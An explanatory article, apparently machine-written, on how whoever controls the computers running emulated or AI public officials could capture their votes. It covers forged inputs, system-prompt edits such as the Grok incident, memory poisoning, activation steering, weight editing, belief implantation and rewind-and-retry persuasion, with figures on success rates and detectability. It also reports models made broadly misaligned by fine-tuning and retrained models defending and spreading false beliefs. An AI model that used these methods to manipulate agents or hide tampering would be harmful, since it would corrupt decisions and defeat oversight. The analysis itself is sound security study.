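# Capture of emulated or AI officials through control of the hardware they run on

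## What is a digital official, and what does its host control?

A digital official is a brain emulation or AI system that holds a public office, such as lawmaker, minister or judge, or casts a binding vote. Its host is whoever controls the computers it runs on, either physically (with the keys to the building) or administratively (with the passwords). A host can do things to a digital official that nobody can do to a human one, such as pausing its thoughts for an afternoon or restoring it to the state it was in last week. Host capture means gaining control of an official's decisions by controlling its computers, rather than by bribing, threatening or persuading it.

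Digital officials are still mostly hypothetical in 2026. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025). A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain depends on data that scientists plan to collect over five years (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). AI systems are much further along, and Albania gave one the title of minister in 2025, but no national legislature appears to have a digital member that casts binding votes.

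### Emulations and AI models

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and a simulation if it reproduces only the behaviour. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood episode that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. If an elected official later became an emulation, the emulation would have some claim to be the person voters chose, unlike a chatbot trained on her speeches.

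*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the fullest picture of a society of emulations, which he calls ems. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap to make before other kinds of AI reach human ability, then uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what follows. Each em has the mental habits of the human whose brain it copies. Because anyone with spare hardware can copy a willing worker, wages fall close to the cost of renting that hardware. Most ems run much faster than humans, and most are temporary copies that finish a short task and end. Strong central rulers become more feasible, partly because a ruler can run faster than other ems and put short-lived copies in posts that require trust. Hanson thinks giving each em one vote would work badly, and considers weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring.

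Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. An emulated official would then be one continuing mind that a host can stop or copy but can't easily rewrite. The assumption is reasonable for redesign, but it protects the official less than it seems to. Doctors alter moods with drugs they only partly understand, and Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that an emulation could mimic the effects of drugs or neurosurgery in software. Hanson's own account of falling wages also supposes a stage at which 1,000 useful tweaks exist.

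An AI official's general abilities and dispositions come from its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and thousands of instances can run on identical weights at once. The instance serving as the member for a particular district would differ from the others only in its instructions, its context (the material it is currently working from) and any memory stored from earlier sessions. In today's language models, much of this is ordinary text that an administrator can open and rewrite. Sotala expects artificial minds to be easier to modify than emulations because their designers can build them to be. This is only partly true of current models, since their weights are produced by training and are hard for anyone to interpret, but developers routinely retrain weights without interpreting them. A language model also computes only when a program calls it. Between calls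 it is a set of files, so an AI official would routinely spend part of its term paused, and the host would decide when to run it.

### Who raised the worry

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the risks of emulation depend heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security, and in particular on whether owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles (a computer's processing time). Emulation looks comparatively safe if they can, but is more likely to destabilise geopolitics if cycles are easy to steal. They add that emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower chips would make its impact more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest it would perhaps also be safer if scientists scan brains before they fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Open publication of the software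 helps if defenders can keep the computers secure and may do harm if they can't.

Enforceable property rights in computing protect against theft, but they also leave the owner in full control of the machine. This is a problem for public offices, because the owner of the machine that runs a digital official may itself be the threat.

Hanson calls the theft of a copy "mind-theft". He expects that some ems would let anyone copy and run them, but that most would fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar fear in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). He imagines being a digital person without control over the hardware he runs on, so that somebody else could obtain his code and run large numbers of copies in horrible conditions. Both writers are thinking chiefly of the victim.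 Somebody who captures a lawmaker has less interest in tormenting it or putting it to work elsewhere, because they want the power of its office. The official therefore has to stay in office and appear to be working normally.

Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman come closer to the political case. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) is mostly about what humans would owe to software minds that multiply easily, live on little and might gain far more from resources than people do. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) is a broader list of tentative claims, which they do not officially endorse, about consciousness, the welfare of AIs, security, coordination, persuasion and shared knowledge. Several concern hosts directly. Someone could imprison, copy, manipulate or kill a digital mind inside a computer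 without anyone outside seeing it, so Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned machines. They add that where most of the population is digital, a security breach risks "mass murder or alteration".

They also notice a change in incentives. An army that massacres a human population destroys the country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact takes over its production. The same reasoning applies to a parliament. Burning down the building ends its authority, but an attacker who controls the computers its members run on gains a working legislature. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies will have to modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of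 minds. Host capture is a separate danger because it requires no new voters.

### What a host can reach

*Secure homes for digital people* contains, in an appendix on cryptography, a compact description of what running any digital mind involves. The computer repeats one step:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Here S[t] is the official's state at step t, which is everything needed to continue running the official: its memories, its current activity and, for an AI model, its weights and context. C is the program that turns the present state and the latest input into the next state and some output. A snapshot is a saved copy of S at one moment. Unless something like Christiano's encrypted "home" prevents it, the host controls every term in the equation and when each step runs.

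The host controls an official's electricity and scheduling. Each step of the official's computation happens only when a processor executes it, and the scheduler, the part of an operating system that shares out processor time, decides when that is. The host can therefore stop an official by withholding steps, or slow it by granting fewer per second. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so that the same steps produce the same experience however long they take. On that view, the official would not directly feel a slowdown and would experience no time passing during a pause.

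The host also supplies the official's clock. A host that slows an official to a tenth of its normal speed can slow the clock by the same factor, so the official will believe that it is keeping up while a deadline passes. Slowing also raises the question, discussed in a Gizmodo article that quotes Anders Sandberg, of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact properly with people outside.

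A digital official's state is stored in memory chips and on disks, where an administrator can read, copy or change it. After a change, the official computes its next thought from the altered version. If someone forges its memory, the official has no other record in its mind to check the forgery against, whereas a person whose diary has been forged may remember writing something else.

Everything a digital official learns about the world reaches it as data, including colleagues' speeches, constituents' letters and the news. The host can withhold, alter or invent this data, and so deceive the official without changing its mind directly. In his essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky argues that whoever controls the virtual environment a digital person lives in could have "almost unlimited control over them", and concludes that digital people would need enforced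 human rights. The host could also deceive an official that has cameras and outside correspondents, because the camera feed and the correspondence pass through the host's machines too.

The host also controls what the official sends out. If an official votes no, the vote leaves as data, and the host can delay it, drop it or change it to a yes. Changing the vote is the simplest kind of forgery, and it leaves the official's mind and loyalties intact. The usual defence is a digital signature. The official signs its messages with a key, which is a secret number, and anyone can then check that a message came from the holder of the key and wasn't changed on the way. This defence fails if the key is stored in memory that the host can read, because the host can then create a vote that the official never cast and that passes every check.

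Finally, the host can restore an official from a backup. Hanson reckons that ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which would let them recover from a fire or a hacking attack. But whoever controls the archive also chooses which version of the official keeps running. Restarting an official from an earlier snapshot, so that it forgets everything since, is called rewinding. Karnofsky imagines a ruler whose software rewinds a whole society whenever someone else is about to take power.

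In practice, several parties would share these powers. An electricity company can stop an official but do little else. The data centre's owner can remove a disk, a cloud provider's engineers can usually do most of what is on the list, and the supplier of an AI model can change its weights in an update. An intruder who steals an administrator's password has that administrator's powers for as long as the password works, and so also counts as a host for the purposes of capture.

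### An assembly at a thousand times human speed

Suppose a country's legislature has 101 members, all of them digital. When everyone votes, 51 votes carry a motion, and one member switching sides would reverse a 51–50 result. An official's speed ratio is its subjective time divided by clock time, and here each member's is 1,000. For an AI model, which may experience nothing, subjective time can stand for the time a person would need to do the same thinking. This legislature is a fast assembly, meaning a deliberative body whose members think many times faster than biological humans.

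| Clock time | What a member lives through |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 8 hours, a night's sleep | about 11 months |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 week | about 19 years |

The ratio comes from Hanson, who calls an em at this speed a kilo-em and treats it as typical. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions, given enough hardware, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Brain simulations are nowhere near these speeds today. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain even in real time, with simplified neurons, strains current machines.

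Speed affects who the host is likely to be. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs around 10 exaflops, or 10^19 arithmetic operations a second. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. If 10 exaflops is enough for human speed, one member of the assembly running a thousand times faster would need about 10^22 operations a second, and all 101 members would need about 10^24. These figures are very uncertain, but no member would be running on a computer in its own office. Sotala cites an earlier estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that ranges from 10^18 to 10^25 for a single emulation at human speed, and he thinks that AI built on other principles might need much less.

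Distance also favours concentrating the hardware. Hanson calculates that for kilo-ems to meet comfortably in virtual reality, their hardware has to be within 15 kilometres. Light covers 15 kilometres and back in about a tenth of a millisecond, which a member running at a thousand times human speed experiences as a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. So a fast assembly that wants to debate in anything like the normal way ends up on large, specialised machines in one city, quite possibly controlled by one or two hosts. Members content to exchange long written speeches could be hosted further apart.

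Running members at a thousand times human speed also gives the host more chances to interfere. Archiving a copy every five subjective minutes would mean one every 0.3 seconds of clock time, or 288,000 a day for each member. A four-year term would last 4,000 subjective years. Hanson expects minds to grow too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, or a few months of clock time, so the assembly would need a routine for resting its members or replacing them with younger copies well before the next election. Each such routine would give the host a legitimate reason to access a member's state.

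### Capture, bribery and changes of mind

Host capture changes the state a digital official starts from, the time it has to decide, the information it receives, or the vote it sends out. A minister who is bribed or persuaded, by contrast, still uses their own judgement and could have decided otherwise. A rough test for host capture is to ask whether the same official, starting from the same state and following the same debate, would have voted the same way on computers that the suspected captor did not control.

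Some cases are near the border. A host that tells an official "Vote for the budget or I will switch you off" is blackmailing it, and this becomes host capture when the host uses the switch. Lobbyists lie to human members too, but a human member can check with someone else, while an official whose host filters every input cannot. A company that updates an AI member's weights for routine technical reasons may shift that member's votes without wanting any particular result. This is not capture, although the company could use the same means to capture the member.

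It is hard to tell capture from an honest change of mind. An emulation's connections change as it learns, and an AI official's stored memory fills up, so two snapshots taken months apart will differ even without tampering. The problem is worse for officials that run much faster than humans. At 1,000 times human speed, a member who opposed a bill on Monday evening and supports it on Tuesday evening has had 2.7 subjective years to think it over, which is longer than many human politicians take to reverse themselves.

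Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind examine a later modification, observe its effects, and approve or veto it. This safeguard suits changes announced in advance. It is weaker against secret edits, since the host may well be keeping the saved states too. A strict version would also let an official's earlier state overrule what the official has since legitimately learned.

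## How could a host change an official's memory or values?

A host can manipulate an official in several ways. The least invasive is to feed it false information. More invasive methods are to rewrite the instructions it follows, edit what it has stored from earlier work, alter its internal activity while it thinks, or change the weights that determine its dispositions. The most drastic is to delete the official and run something else under its name. The table describes each method for an AI official built like today's AI agents, which are language models that use tools and keep notes between tasks.

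| Method | What it changes | How long it lasts | Access it needs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False inputs | What the official reads and hears | Until the material leaves its context, unless the official stores it | Any channel the official reads | A mismatch with the sender's own copy |
| Altered instructions | The standing text the official reads before each task | Until someone changes the text back | Permission to edit one piece of text | The edited text and its change log, if the host keeps one |
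| Altered stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Until someone corrects the note and everything the official built on it | Write access to a database | A mismatch with backups or with other people's records |
| Steering | Activity inside the model as it computes | Only while the host applies it | Control of the program that runs the model | Nothing in the weights or instructions |
| Retraining or weight editing | The weights | Permanently, in every instance that uses those weights | The weights file and, for retraining, processor time | A file that no longer matches the original, and often odd behaviour elsewhere |
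| Replacement | Everything | Permanently | All the official's files and its signing key | Gaps in whatever the old official knew but never recorded |

A captor who wants to control one vote would probably alter the official's stored memory rather than retrain the official. Experiments on language models suggest that altering memory achieves the most for the least access, because agents rarely question their own notes. Retraining is more powerful, but it tends to disturb behaviour the captor wanted to leave alone.

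### False inputs and altered instructions

Researchers have studied false inputs mostly as prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Stronger models resist the cruder versions. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested agents that handle cryptocurrency and found that injected instructions almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of their four models. A host has an easier job because it doesn't need to insert instructions. It can forge an ordinary report with plausible figures, and the report may not look suspicious unless somebody compares it with the sender's copy.

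An AI official would also read standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, before each task, and a host could change its behaviour with a small edit to them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock.

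According to xAI, a change to Grok's instructions, with no change to its weights, was enough to put one political claim into replies across a large platform. The person responsible was apparently an insider with editing access. Users noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. Far fewer people would have seen the effects of an instruction that applied only when a particular bill reached a particular committee.

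Grok also told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. Experiments suggest that such disclosure is typical when a model's instructions have changed but its weights have not. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it questions that depended on those facts. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the instructions as its source, even in its reasoning. The unmodified model scored 0.09 on simple questions, and when it went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the instructions.

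Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on documents covering ten thousand other false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked part of the prompt. The score on facts the model had never seen rose to 0.86. In one pair of examples, the retrained model presented the false fact as established, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated. The researchers wanted to help with safety testing, since a model that believes it is not being tested may show how it really behaves. A captor could use the same method to retrain an official once and then change the official's beliefs by editing a line of text.

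The implanted beliefs weakened when a user pushed back over several turns. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning its instructions. This raised some scores further, but they warn that training against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the results might be stronger or weaker in a larger model.

### Stored memory

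*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term memory in current agents as holding facts, records of past actions and their results, and procedures for repeating a task. Agents treat the entries they retrieve as trusted knowledge, and current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. Dash and colleagues attacked two agent systems from outside by planting text in material the agents would read during normal work, and succeeded about half the time on average. They excluded attackers who can edit the memory directly, as a host can.

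In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how such an entry affects an agent's later behaviour. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. In each run they added one malicious instruction to a single result that the agent read, then counted how often the agent later did what the attacker wanted. On sequences that stayed within one kind of work, the planted instruction changed GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When a second model had refined the wording of the attack, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

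The effect was weaker when the agent already had about 50 earlier conversations in memory, because the planted text had to compete with them for retrieval. It then influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one memory system. An official with years of experience would be closer to this case. But unlike Yang and colleagues' attacker, a host could delete the competing entries or change how the system searches its memory.

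False entries also spread. An agent that acted on a planted instruction sometimes wrote new notes about what it had done, and later retrieved those notes along with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction can look like an established requirement when several entries support it.

Patlan and colleagues come closest to studying a host's position, because they consider insiders who can write to the database. In one test, they inserted an instruction into an agent's stored history to send all future transfers to a different address. The agent then redirected a legitimate transfer on a test network, although the request itself contained nothing suspicious. In their wider benchmark, attacks using false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model. Some tasks involved voting in a DAO, an online organisation whose members vote on proposals. In one example,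 the user asks the agent to change a vote to "abstain", but the planted memory contains an instruction to support a proposal first and describes this as already approved.

Training helped much more than warnings in the instructions, which did little to stop these attacks. When Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion weights on examples of false memories, the attacks' success rate on simple one-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model remained as useful for ordinary tasks. However, most of the false memories in these experiments told the agent to do something. A host that wanted to mislead a legislator could instead change the legislator's memory of a figure or of what a witness had said, and training a model to resist commands in its memory would not obviously protect against this.

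### Steering the official while it thinks

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, and uses them to produce the next word. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to character traits, and call them persona vectors. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to find one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers collect pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic responses, record the model's average activations for each, and take the mean difference:

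x = (1/n) × Σ (P[i] − N[i])

Here P[i] and N[i] are the activations for the i-th altruistic and non-altruistic responses, n is the number of pairs, and x points from less altruistic to more altruistic. Adding a multiple of x to the activations while the model runs makes the model more altruistic, and subtracting it makes the model less so.

The strength of the adjustment can be controlled. In *PERSONA* (2026), researchers varied the strength of several persona vectors and gave the model a standard personality questionnaire at each setting. For most traits, the scores rose almost in proportion to the strength, with correlations above 0.9. Scores for dependability levelled off, possibly because the model's developers had already trained it to be reliable. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) emphasises that persona vectors change behaviour across almost all contexts.

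Steering can also produce bad values. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave one 14-billion-weight model the same text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. Nadaf then added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activations, without retraining it. Increasing the strength of this added vector raised the share of misaligned answers (those another model scored as harmful or malicious) to 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

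Steering would appeal to a captor because it can be temporary. A host could make a minister more deferential during a cabinet meeting and then stop, and the minister's weights and instructions would match the approved versions throughout. But steering changes a whole trait, so the minister would also defer to the opposition, and on matters the captor doesn't care about. None of these experiments followed a model through months of public work, so they provide little evidence about whether colleagues would find the change odd.

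### Retraining and editing the weights

Retraining can spill over in the same way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The wider effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so what the model learned seems to depend on the intention the examples implied.

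Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have since run the most systematic comparison, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out items too close to the training topic. Control models trained on the same questions with good answers barely changed. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviours had worsened.

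A captor who retrains an official to favour one contractor therefore risks changing the rest of its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. But an inspector might read every document in a training set and find nothing to object to. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment from individually harmless data, such as statements of aesthetic preference.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think narrow training strengthens a bad persona that the model already contains, others emphasise the intent implied by the data, and others look to the training process itself. Nadaf's experiments support the first explanation. When he removed the persona direction from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. The effect is also uncertain from one model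 to the next. At the model size he studied, insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the security-course version produced 4.5% to 8.0%, which is if anything the reverse of the original finding. He also tried three ways of removing the disposition by editing the weights after training, and none worked. An official altered by retraining may therefore need its original weights restored, because repairing the altered ones may not work.

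Changing a particular belief requires more precision. The best-known early method, ROME (2022), finds the layer of a model that holds a fact and overwrites the fact with a small update to that layer. Its successor, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Both methods damage the model when used repeatedly. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), their accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first 250 updates. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each update to reduce interference with existing knowledge, can edit up to 3,000 facts in sequence, according to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025). Repeated editing remained a research problem in 2026, when MEMIT still scored close to zero in the tests reported in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026).

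A captor might need only one edit, so the damage done by a 250th would matter little to it. It would care more about whether the official can reason with the new belief, and ROME-style weight edits often fail when a question takes more than one step. A legislator edited this way might quote the false cost of a bridge in its speech, then use the true cost to work out the tax needed to pay for it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports a fix that stores the fact redundantly across several layers. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, or 96%, which implies an improvement from about 16% to about 32%.

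Retraining on a large number of documents works better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 70-billion-weight model believe 24 false facts, some plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) and some absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared persuasive instructions, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that took the false fact for granted. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Instructions worked until somebody challenged the model, and then it often gave up the belief. Beliefs implanted by documents mostly survived, even when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also mostly survived four turns of argument with another model, which the retrained model sometimes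 tried to persuade of the false fact.

The absurd facts stayed fragile, and simple statistical tests on the model's activations could detect most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. This should worry anyone relying on an AI official, because the beliefs a captor would want to implant are mostly plausible. An official would have little reason to doubt that a particular hospital is over budget, though it would have strong reasons to reject a new law of gravity.

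If 30 members of an assembly share one model, retraining it would alter 30 votes at once. A host that wanted to change only one member would have to load a separate version for that member and hide the difference.

### Replacement

Replacing the official with another mind gives the captor complete control, but it is hard to do. Bostrom and Shulman note that the hardware one digital mind occupies could cheaply be repurposed for copies of another. The captor would also need the official's signing key and enough of its history to imitate it. A language model with the official's files could probably manage routine correspondence, but it would have to invent answers about anything the official had never written down. Hanson expects ems to be able to verify whom they are dealing with, and to want reliable records of their copy history. Colleagues who had worked with a member for many subjective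 years would also be hard to fool. A captor who can get the vote by altering one note has little reason to risk replacing the official.

### How editable is an emulation?

Hanson assumes that ems can be changed only by a limited set of tweaks, whereas Bostrom and Shulman expect interventions that can "directly reprogram" digital minds' goals and reward systems. They differ largely because they make different assumptions about how well the brain is understood.

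Hanson supposes that engineers learn how brain cells turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, and which cells connect to which, without learning what the patterns mean. They could build an emulation with that knowledge, but a host could not use it to find which of the emulation's many trillions of connections store the memory of last Monday's briefing. He also expects emulations to arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities, so nobody would have a superhuman AI neuroscientist to help with the decoding.

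Bostrom and Shulman are writing about an era of advanced AI, when they expect technology to give fairly fine-grained control even over the motivation of biological humans. That would require a mature science of how brains produce desires. Their claim covers AI systems as well as emulations, and an AI may have a reward system that its developers designed. In 2026 the order of events looks closer to the one they assume, because AI is far ahead of brain emulation. If AI systems do much of the neuroscience that emulation needs, the first emulations may be better understood than Hanson expected.

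Persona vectors also suggest that a host might need less understanding than either view implies. Researchers found the altruism vector without interpreting the model's weights; they needed only complete access to its activity. A host would have similar access to an emulation, and could compare its activity when it gave in with its activity when it resisted. Hanson himself thinks ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. But this is an argument by analogy, and traits in a human brain may not line up with any convenient direction in its neurons' activity. Nadaf's model represents each piece of text with 5,120 numbers per layer, while a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

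If the analogy holds, emulations and AI officials would be vulnerable in opposite ways. A single memory is the easiest thing to change in an AI official, because it is often a line of text in a database. Changing the official's values takes more work. In an emulation, methods that resemble drugs might shift general mood or deference fairly early, while finding and rewriting one memory could remain impossible for a long time. A host that wanted an emulated official to misremember a briefing would do better to fake the briefing itself, or to restore the official to an earlier state and brief it again.

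### A chair who misremembers one briefing

Suppose an AI official chairs the nine-member procurement committee of the fast assembly. On Monday a human auditor tells the chair in confidence that a company bidding to run the national water system failed three of its last eight safety inspections. The chair stores this in a note, and an administrator working for the company changes "failed three" to "failed none". On Tuesday the committee approves the contract by five votes to four, with the chair in the majority.

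By the time of the vote, 2.7 subjective years have passed for the chair. In that time it has told colleagues that the company's record is clean, answered their questions and removed an inspection clause it considered unnecessary. The resulting documents are genuine, carry the chair's signature and repeat the error, so correcting the original note would no longer be enough. The administrator might even restore the note after the vote. It would then appear to an inquiry that the chair had misreported an accurate record.

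A bribed chair would be easier to catch than an altered one. Bribery involves at least two people who know what happened, either of whom may confess, and usually a payment or promise that investigators can trace. The bribed chair also has to lie about its reasons, and questioning can expose the lie. The altered chair gained nothing and has nothing to confess. It can testify honestly that nobody influenced it, and the reasons it gives follow from what it remembers. Bribery generally requires an official to act knowingly, so the altered chair would not be guilty of it. The administrator is the person to prosecute, but the host controls the logs and backups that contain the best evidence.

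The accusation also sounds weak, because saying that the chair's memory is false sounds the same as saying that the chair is mistaken, which losing sides say after most votes. The auditor could object, but on Tuesday it would be one person's recollection against the chair's, and years of consistent paperwork would support the chair. The chair might also defend its version vigorously, as Slocum and colleagues' retrained models did.

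A chair whose memory has been altered still wants safe water. If the auditor produced a signed copy of the inspection results, the chair might well accept that its memory was wrong and ask the committee to vote again. If the captor had changed the chair's values instead, it could read the same results, agree that they were accurate, and still vote for the company. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a mind that has acquired new motives no longer wants to change back.

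## What could a host gain by copying and rewinding an official?

A host can get the vote it wants without editing the official's memory or values. It saves a snapshot of the official, shows the official some input and watches the response. If the response isn't the one it wants, the host restores the snapshot and tries a different input, and it could try a billion inputs until one works. Christiano describes this attack in *Secure homes for digital people* as a limitation of his own proposal, an encrypted home that would stop anyone from tampering with a digital person's mind. Encryption can guarantee that every run of the person is valid, but on an ordinary computer it can't limit how many valid runs an attacker makes.

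Suppose the host wants a member of the fast assembly to support a bill that would give the host a long contract. It runs a ten-minute private meeting between the member and a constituent many times, varying who the constituent is, what they say and which letters the member has just read. In most runs the member stays opposed. In one, it hears a story about a flooded town at a moment when it has doubts, and it promises to vote yes. The host keeps that run and deletes the others. The member remembers only one good conversation, in which it reached its decision through its own reasoning.

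The rough test for host capture is whether the official would have voted the same way on honest computers. That test does not detect this attack, because replaying the winning meeting on honest computers would produce the same promise. The host captures the official by choosing the meeting. A better question here is what the official would have decided if the host had left its inputs alone.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

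If one approach works with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. With p = 1/10,000, a single approach is almost hopeless, but 30,000 approaches succeed at least once about 95% of the time. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a ten-minute meeting takes 0.6 seconds of clock time, which gives these figures:

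| Chance per try | Tries for a 95% chance | Time with one copy | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 21 days | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 208 days | 2 days |

Hardware limits how far the host can move to the right of the table. Running a hundred extra copies would take about as much computing power as running the whole 101-member assembly. If the host has hardware for only one copy, the real member lives through 208 subjective days while the copy works through its 30,000 meetings, and a speech that would have persuaded the member at the start may no longer work. To avoid this, the host would have to pause the real member during the search or replace it with the winning copy, which would know nothing of those 208 days.

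The host can also break a difficult persuasion into stages. If the member has to make three concessions in turn, each with a 1 in 100 chance, a single uninterrupted run gets all three once in a million times. A host that saves a new snapshot after each concession needs about 100 tries per stage, or 300 altogether. Christiano similarly argues that someone may be wary in almost every situation, but the attacker needs to find only one where they let their guard down, and can escalate from there.

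### When the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Thirty thousand versions of the same bad argument are not independent, so they are closer to one try than to 30,000. If the member opposes the bill because it would close a hospital they were elected to save, p may be zero for every script the host can write. If the official's computation has no random element, repeating an input produces the same response, so only new inputs count as tries.

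Averages can also mislead the host. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied language models that attempt a problem many times and succeed if any attempt is right. On each of 128 maths problems, the chance of failing every time shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because some problems had such tiny success rates that they stayed unsolved through attempt after attempt. The average success rate after k attempts is

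1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

where f(p) describes how common each success rate is among the problems. On a single problem, doubling the number of attempts squares the failure rate, so 5% becomes 0.25%. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, doubling the attempts only halves the average failure rate, from 5% to about 2.5%.

Votes in an assembly probably differ in the same way. Suppose that on one bill in ten the member is wavering and p is 1/1,000, while on the other nine nothing the host can stage will change the member's vote. The average chance per try is still 1/10,000, but 30,000 tries succeed on only about 10% of bills, compared with 95% if every bill had that average chance. Rewinding would then mostly win votes on which the member was already undecided, though in a closely divided assembly those may be the votes the host needs.

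Before searching for a script that would sway a copied official, a host could estimate from a small test whether the search was worth running. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) shows how to predict, from a test sample in which a behaviour never appears, how often it will appear across a much larger number of queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 to forecast the worst results in the rest. They reliably estimated the chance that at least one unseen query would cross a given threshold of harm. Developers can use these methods to test a model before releasing it, and a host could use them on a copied official, running a few hundred meetings to estimate how many thousand more it would need. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the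 tested ones, so they would probably underestimate the chances of a host that improved its scripts as it went.

### Secrets and forecasts

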